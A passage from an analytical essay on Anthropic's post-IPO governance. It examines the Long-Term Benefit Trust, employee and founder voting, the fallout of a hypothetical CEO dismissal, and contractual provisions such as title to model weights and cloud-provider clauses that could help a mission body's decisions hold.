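The cover of the prospectus describes these employee votes as covering "certain limited matters". Employees can't use them to choose directors, since the Trust and Founder LLC elect all of them, or to decide how Anthropic trains and sells its models. Popular AI describes the limited matters as specified protections, which suggests that employees help decide whether particular safeguards can be changed. The most important of these safeguards is evidently the Trust itself. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule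 the Trust if the employees join them.

So neither group can do it alone. Founders who wanted to escape the Trust's oversight would need to convince their staff, many of whom presumably joined Anthropic partly because of its mission, and staff who were angry with the Trust would need the founders' support. If the two groups disagree, the Trust keeps its powers even though it has almost no money and very few people of its own.

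But founders and employees are most likely to agree with each other when the Trust dismisses a popular chief executive. At OpenAI, 91% of employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return, enough to meet almost any threshold a company might set for an employee vote. The threshold would matter much more if the staff were divided.

A vote also removes the risk that normally discourages a revolt. Calder's engineers risked giving up a good job for nothing if too few colleagues followed them, but an employee who votes to bring back the old chief executive loses nothing if the vote fails. She therefore doesn't need to learn from a rival's job offer or a public letter what her colleagues will do.

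A secret ballot can also protect a body that guards a company's mission. Some OpenAI employees probably signed their colleagues' letter because they were afraid to be among the last who hadn't. If Anthropic's employees could vote in secret, those who privately agreed with the trustees could safely say so, and the trustees might have more support than a public petition would suggest.

### What happened to the failsafe

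From the start, Anthropic let a large enough majority of stockholders overrule the Trust. It explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it included this failsafe because the arrangement was an experiment and might need correcting. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained directors, since by then the company would have more experience and less need to make changes. Anthropic did not publish the thresholds. Reports later put the figure at 85%, in which case holders of a little over 15% of the votes could have blocked an attempt to overrule the Trust.

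*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised this secrecy. It objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that outsiders could not check how easily. Anthropic had never shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders might not need to use the failsafe, because trustees who expected to lose their powers would have a reason to avoid opposing them.

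Older versions of the charter partly supported this. On certain matters listed in a private agreement, the company needed consent from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred investors, according to loops. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, so the Trust's four directors could not have decided these matters on their own. That rule was no longer in the charter by September 2026.

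The September charter also gave stockholders no way to override the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required both the trustees' consent and a supermajority of several classes of stockholders. This led loops to infer that any failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

On 26 October Anthropic made the trust and founder agreements public as exhibits to its prospectus, and a new charter replaced the old one with the offering. The 85% figure comes from the old arrangement, under which investors could have combined to overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz reads the new arrangement as shifting that power to the founders and employees.

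This change weakens one of the main arguments for a failsafe. Fried and Reiter approved of Anthropic's failsafe because it could deter trustees from going too far. But public investors can no longer combine to stop the trustees, except by casting the deciding votes when the founders are deadlocked. The new failsafe mainly protects management from the Trust. Founders and employees own a lot of stock, so they would often want what other investors want. But they may also want to keep their jobs, or a leader they admire, even if that harms everyone else.

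Anthropic could reply that founders and employees know and care more about the mission than investors do, so they are better judges of whether the trustees have made a mistake. This is plausible when the trustees misunderstand the technology, but less reassuring when the trustees think everyone at the company has talked themselves into taking a risk.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust's share ceases to exist or passes to someone who should not hold it. The aim, according to the prospectus, is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but those provisions would be a weak substitute for the Trust because they require so little of directors.

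The Trust can appoint four directors whom neither the founders nor the investors chose, and those directors can dismiss a chief executive, so "powerless" is too strong a word for it today. The criticism is more convincing about what would happen after a dismissal.

### If the trustees dismissed the chief executive

If the trustees wanted to remove the chief executive because he wanted to release a model they considered too dangerous, they would need the votes of four of the seven directors, since they can't dismiss him themselves. If the vacant seat is still unfilled, they would have to fill it first, because a 3–3 vote would fail. All four of their directors would then have to agree, since the founders control the other three seats. If one of the four, such as Hastings, had doubts, the trustees could replace him. The Trust owns the only share of its class, so under Delaware's usual rules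 it could do this in a day by signing a consent, unless the new charter forbids it.

The dismissal would be valid, but both Amodeis would remain on the board because the Trust can't remove directors elected by the founders. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, were able to remove Greg Brockman from their board. Daniela Amodei also sits on Anthropic's nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent, but exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of most directors. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust has that control.

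The founders would then decide whether to fight the trustees. The Amodeis would need the support of two of the other five founders to control Founder LLC's vote. If three founders sided with the trustees and one couldn't decide, there would be no majority, and the votes of the founders' share would follow those of public investors. The seven founders may not always agree. At OpenAI, co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start the dismissal of Sam Altman and then changed sides.

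If the founders and employees voted to overrule the Trust, they could presumably install a new board and reinstate the chief executive. A public company usually needs several weeks to organise a stockholder vote, though its charter can allow a faster process. Until the vote, the Trust's directors would be in charge and could explain their actions to the staff. OpenAI's board did not have time to do this, and apparently did not want to.

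Staff might walk out before the ballot. Those who left for a competitor would lose their Class E votes, which would weaken the case for reinstatement in the ballot, but the walkout could still succeed by frightening the directors. As with OpenAI, no rival could easily afford to hire everyone, but a few hundred researchers could easily find work. Employees also now own publicly traded shares, which closed at $88.91 on 20 November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). After a dismissal, staff could watch the value of their savings fall by the minute, whereas OpenAI's employees had to guess what a delayed share sale would be worth.

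Investors couldn't outvote anyone, but their opinion would show in that price. Anthropic is likely to ask them for patience in its first years on the stock market while it spends heavily, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). But it needs their money less urgently than OpenAI did in 2023. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the offering, and Zinner reports that the offering and a private sale alongside it raised about $117 billion after costs. Together that is almost $250 billion, enough for the board to get through a few bad months without new funding.

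Computing power would be harder to do without. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the prospectus lists $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Several suppliers are also lenders and shareholders. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Some of the money promised by Google and Amazon depends on Anthropic's revenue or on how much capacity it takes. If a long dispute drove customers away, Anthropic could miss those targets when it most needed the money.

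No single supplier is as important to Anthropic as Microsoft was to OpenAI in 2023. Amazon, Google and Broadcom would all lose a huge customer if Anthropic collapsed, and Broadcom had bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock as recently as 20 November. They would probably most want the company to keep running under anyone who could keep the staff. Anthropic's smaller contract to use computers belonging to xAI, a rival developer, might be less secure, because either side can end it on 90 days' notice (PitchBook, 2026).

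Google's position is the closest to Microsoft's. It supplies Anthropic, bought another $10 billion of its stock in November, and builds competing models, so it could offer the researchers both jobs and the machines to continue their work. Google's shares in Anthropic would lose value if it hired them, but Microsoft prepared to hire OpenAI's staff despite having billions at stake in the company, because it feared losing them to somebody else.

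The trustees' best chance would be to divide their opponents. If four founders accepted the dismissal, or enough employees refused to vote against it, nobody could legally take away the Trust's powers, and a founder who stayed might persuade the researchers to stay too. Without either group, the trustees would have formal authority for a few weeks before the staff could vote them out.

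## Provisions that would help a mission body's decision hold

Anthropic's trustees could validly dismiss a chief executive and still lose to the founders and staff within weeks. A mission body has to improve its chances beforehand, because nobody will grant it new powers during a revolt. It can try to make staff more willing to accept its decision, keep the company valuable if people leave, or make it harder for them to restart the work elsewhere. Most such provisions need the agreement of the people they would restrain.

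### What founders and investors will accept

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2026) argues that formal control of a young company often matters less than control of something it can't do without. Venture capitalists pay in instalments, so a company that is running out of cash has to listen to them whatever its charter provides. Large technology companies supply money and computers. A famous founder can threaten to leave, and investors may think the company is worth little without the founder.

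Weiss gives an example in which even a perfectly sincere mission body gives in. Suppose a product is worth 5 to society without an extra safety feature and 15 with it, and an investor threatens to cut off funding unless the company releases the product immediately. The mission body prefers 5 to nothing, so it gives in, and society misses out on 10. If the product is instead worth −5 without the feature and 5 with it, the mission body lets the company close, and society misses out on 5. Directors who put safety above everything else would not give in, but Weiss thinks they would also block products that do more good than harm.

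The example assumes that the company would fail without this investor's money. Anthropic has almost $250 billion, so investors would find it hard to threaten, but its suppliers of computing power might find it easier. Weiss accepts that mission bodies can work better in companies that depend less on investors' capital, partners' computers or founders' knowledge.

Strong mission bodies also make a company more expensive to finance, because investors who can't influence its sale will want cheaper shares. Founders may also put in less effort if outsiders can replace them on debatable safety grounds. Weiss thinks only a few celebrity companies can afford a strong mission body. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), a law firm's note on venture finance, similarly reports that companies can get unusual terms only in the narrow part of the market where investors compete hardest. Founders who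 want a strong mission body should therefore create it while investors are competing to invest. OpenAI's investors reportedly pushed harder against its structure as it needed more of their money.

### Staff, money and information

A mission body with its own specialists could read test results and talk to researchers without going through management. Thirty specialists at $1 million each would cost $30 million a year, which is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic gives its Trust only modest funding to cover expenses.

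Specialists would not fully close the information gap. Weiss points out that even technically skilled directors rarely know as much about a new product as the people who spent years building it. If directors also distrust those people, they may block a safe product. Weiss suggests that professional mission bodies could each serve several companies, which would share the cost, although rival companies would worry about keeping their secrets.

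Whoever funds the specialists can stop funding them, as Unilever did with the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. An endowment would therefore be safer than an annual grant. The right to information should be in a charter or contract that management can't change alone.

### A successor and an explanation

Before voting to remove a chief executive, a board can ask a successor to commit to defending the decision, and it can prepare evidence to share with staff within an hour of the vote. OpenAI's board did neither in 2023. The main risk is a leak, since anyone the board consults may warn the chief executive. If the board reviews a standing succession plan every year, talking to a possible successor looks routine.

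The successor can still back out, and no court would force her to take the job. Today's directors also cannot safely promise that a future board will appoint her, because Delaware directors must use their own judgement when the time comes. Having two willing candidates is therefore much better than having one.

### Delays instead of dismissals

Staff are less likely to resign over a postponed product than over the loss of a leader they admire. In the earlier example, an engineer at Calder got 10 if everyone stayed and 4 if she left, so her tipping share was one half. If dismissing the chief executive reduces the 10 to 6, her tipping share falls to one sixth. If a three-month delay reduces the 10 only to 9, her tipping share is five twelfths.

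*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus giving its board the final say over a dangerous model. Fan and Nguyen, two other law professors, want corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI startups. A company would then not have to persuade its investors to accept one.

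Delaware law already lets a company agree by contract not to act without a stockholder's consent. Weiss explains that a recent amendment, section 122(18), expressly permits this. Directors can't sign such a contract if doing so would breach their duties, but courts rarely second-guess directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest.

A delay costs revenue and may achieve little if a competitor releases a similar model. Fried and Reiter cite a report that Anthropic decided in February 2026 that it would no longer pause work on dangerous models if a competitor had already released one as good or better. A release veto also depends on managers to report problems, so it is a poor remedy when the chief executive is dishonest.

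### Title to the weights

A mission body could own the model weights and license them to the company on the condition that the company obeys the mission body's valid decisions. Staff who left would need to train a new model, and managers who stayed would need the mission body's permission to keep using the old one. This applies Hart and Moore's argument about assets to software.

However, weights are easier to copy than a factory, so legal title to them would not be enough on its own. The mission body could also hold one of two digital keys needed to copy or run the model, much as a trusted outsider can keep a Chinese company's seal. The second key would give thieves another target, and a mistake with it could cut off millions of customers.

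Existing companies would find the transfer difficult. A Delaware company needs approval from its board and from holders of a majority of the voting stock to dispose of substantially all its assets. Lenders and investors would also provide less money to a company that doesn't own its main product. Founders could avoid much of this by setting up the licence when they start the company.

The company could escape the arrangement by training a new model that the licence didn't cover, so the mission body would need title to later models too. The mission body would have to rely mostly on trade secrets law against departing staff. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can stop someone from using stolen secrets but can't simply forbid them to take a new job. Researchers could still leave with what they know about training the next model.

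### Cloud and licence contracts

In a dispute, a cloud provider may receive instructions from two people who both claim to run the company. Its contract could require it to follow whoever the mission body certifies and forbid it from reducing service because the chief executive has changed. A licence could also forbid a partner from using the company's former staff to build new models from the company's weights. Such a clause might have made Microsoft's 2023 offer to OpenAI's researchers less attractive.

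Suppliers would want something in return for giving up this influence. They might also break the contract and pay damages if they thought the staff were worth more than the damages, as Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's team suggests. The mission body should be a party to the contract, because otherwise the company and the supplier could agree to remove the clause.

A harsher clause would require the supplier to switch off the computers if management disobeyed. That would hurt customers immediately and give managers a strong reason to find another supplier, as Nexperia's Chinese unit did when head office stopped sending wafers. The neutral version is probably more useful because it would keep the company running while the new chief executive takes over.

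### Limits on hiring the whole staff

A mission body can't rely on non-compete agreements to stop researchers from joining a competitor. California voids almost all such agreements, and since 2024 it has applied the rule to those signed in other states. An exception for owners who sell their business could allow a non-compete to bind founders after a takeover, but not ordinary employees.

The promise would have to come from the partner instead. A cloud company might agree not to hire more than a tenth of the developer's staff in the year after a change of chief executive. Antitrust law is the main obstacle. The US Justice Department can prosecute employers for a bare agreement not to hire each other's workers. In 2010 it sued Apple, Google and four other companies over promises not to approach each other's staff.

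Courts are more tolerant when the promise is a necessary part of a genuine collaboration. In *Aya Healthcare Services v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), a federal appeals court accepted a staffing agency's promise not to solicit its partner's employees. But a promise not to hire employees restricts them more than a promise not to approach them, and California courts have struck down a broad no-hire clause between two companies. A short clause in a real cloud contract might survive, but an agreement among all leading AI developers would be very risky.

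Weiss describes deals in which Amazon, Google and Microsoft hired staff from Adept, Character.AI and Inflection respectively and licensed the startups' technology, without buying the companies. The licence fees repaid the startups' investors. A mission body that can veto only a sale of the company might have no say in such a deal, so its veto should also cover major licences. A rival could still hire the staff without a licence, but the investors would then get nothing from the rival and would have less reason to support the move.

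Any hiring limit also reduces what employees can earn by removing a company that would compete to hire them. They would probably resent it, and it wouldn't bind companies that hadn't signed.

### Shares for the staff

Shares that vest over several years discourage staff from leaving unless a rival compensates them for the unvested shares they would give up, but they also give staff a reason to oppose any decision that lowers the share price. Longer vesting could therefore make a safety decision harder to enforce, even if it reduces ordinary turnover.

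Letting staff sell some shares every year would reduce what they have at stake in any one decision. A private company could also arrange for a planned share sale to go ahead at the agreed price even if the chief executive leaves, though buyers would charge for that promise. Managers could undo most of these terms by speeding up vesting before a dispute, so the mission body should have to approve any changes to them.

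An employer can make unvested shares lapse when an employee leaves for any reason. But if it takes back vested shares because she joined a competitor, California courts would probably treat that as a forbidden non-compete.

### A vote by the staff

A company could let its staff vote in secret on a chief executive's dismissal a month or two after it happens. People who disliked the decision would have a reason to stay until the ballot, and the board would have time to present its evidence. The drawback is weeks of campaigning, during which the dismissed chief executive could make promises that the board couldn't match.

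Delaware law gives formal votes mainly to stockholders, which may be why Anthropic created a special class of stock for its employees. Without such a class, directors can treat a staff ballot only as advice, because they can't hand their judgement over to employees. The advice could still be valuable, because a secret ballot might show the board more support than a public letter did.

### Someone who can act within days

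Powers are of little use if nobody can enforce them in time. Fried and Reiter report that groups of stockholders can enforce the terms of Anthropic's Trust if they have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. But those stockholders may be the people the trustees are trying to overrule. The company could also name an independent enforcer and agree in advance that an emergency arbitrator will decide within a few days who is in charge.

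Attorneys general have more authority, but Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials have the will, resources or political influence to use it effectively. The notice that OpenAI must give California would be more useful if it also covered changes to the board during a dispute. A regulator with its own technical staff could act faster, as the Dutch court did at Nexperia.

Any of these officials can be wrong or have political motives. The voters who elect an attorney general may also include the people opposing the mission body, as at Hershey.

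### Should the staff be able to stop the board?

All these provisions would also help a mission body's decision hold when the decision was wrong. OpenAI's directors acted on allegations they had barely checked, and most of the people who opposed them knew the company much better than they did. Staff refusal is also one of the few checks that work without legal action. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it.

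A captured board would be worse than a mistaken one. Suppose a government gained influence over a company's trustees and had them appoint a chief executive who would remove the safeguards from its models. Researchers who refused to do the work might be the last people able to prevent it. The trustees would be much more likely to succeed if they owned the weights, had the cloud provider's support and had left the researchers with nowhere else to work.

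Founders can choose the first trustees carefully, but protections that nobody can remove will also cover later trustees they never met. Fried and Reiter argue that nobody in 2000 would have imagined the fight that later directors of Ben & Jerry's would start with Unilever.

However, staff refusal also stops good decisions, and employees have their own money at stake. Suppose a board makes 100 dismissals, 70 sound and 30 mistaken, and staff overturn 42 of the sound ones and 27 of the mistaken ones. Their refusal does more good than harm only if letting a mistaken dismissal stand is over one and a half times as harmful as overturning a sound one. If better explanations reduced the 42 to 14, refusal would do more good than harm even if letting a mistaken dismissal stand were only a little over half as harmful as overturning a sound one.

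This is a reason to prefer provisions that help staff tell a good decision from a bad one. Specialists, a proper explanation and a delayed ballot all help with this. Limits on hiring, like title to the weights, only make the board stronger, so both need an outside check or an expiry date.

Supporters of mission bodies can also point out that these provisions don't force anyone to keep working. A board that loses its researchers still loses most of what it controls, even if no partner is waiting to hire them all at once. But a researcher is less likely to quit if she would have to give up her income than if she has a guaranteed job elsewhere.

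Another option is to let investors remove directors, but only gradually. According to Fried and Reiter, holders of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's other shares can remove a third of its directors within twelve months. That would be three of the current nine. The Foundation would choose their replacements, so investors can disrupt a reckless board without taking it over.

Fried and Reiter also thought investors would be unlikely to use Anthropic's original failsafe if humanity were really at risk, partly because they would fear public criticism. This seems optimistic, because in a dispute people would disagree about whether the danger existed, and investors who stood to lose billions would have a strong reason to believe it didn't.

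### If AI does the research

Staff can stop a board only while the company needs them. The best public evidence on how quickly this may be changing is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes some 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

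Under Anthropic's own policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* on 6 November that the company had already crossed this threshold. Four days later Anthropic said it had, based on what it expected from future models.

METR measured the pace of research, so the effect on researchers' bargaining power has to be inferred. Faster research doesn't necessarily make people dispensable. If coding is half of the work and AI does it instantly, output can double, but people still have to do the other half, and each of them now accounts for twice as much output. In a discussion of a note by METR's Thomas Kwa on Anthropic's researchers, one reader described testing more product ideas with AI but finding good ones "about as often as before".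 People with good ideas may therefore gain power for a while. There would be fewer of them, which would make it easier for them to organise, but a rival would also need to make fewer job offers to hire them away.

When Calder would be worth only 30 without its staff, Harrow needed a better than even chance of success to justify enforcing its decision. If AI could also do the remaining half, raising that value to 55, Harrow should enforce its decision whenever the chance of success was above one in seven.

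The mission body would not necessarily gain from this. Managers usually control the passwords, the computers and the instructions that AI systems receive, so a chief executive who needed hardly any staff could ignore the trustees more easily. Trustees who held one of the keys to the weights would be in a stronger position, but few researchers would be left to refuse if the trustees themselves went wrong. A small group of employees who left might also rebuild the company faster, if they could get good models and enough computing power.

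It may be hard to tell when this point is near. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure. A company that wants checks on whoever controls its weights and computers should therefore agree on those checks while its researchers can still insist on them.
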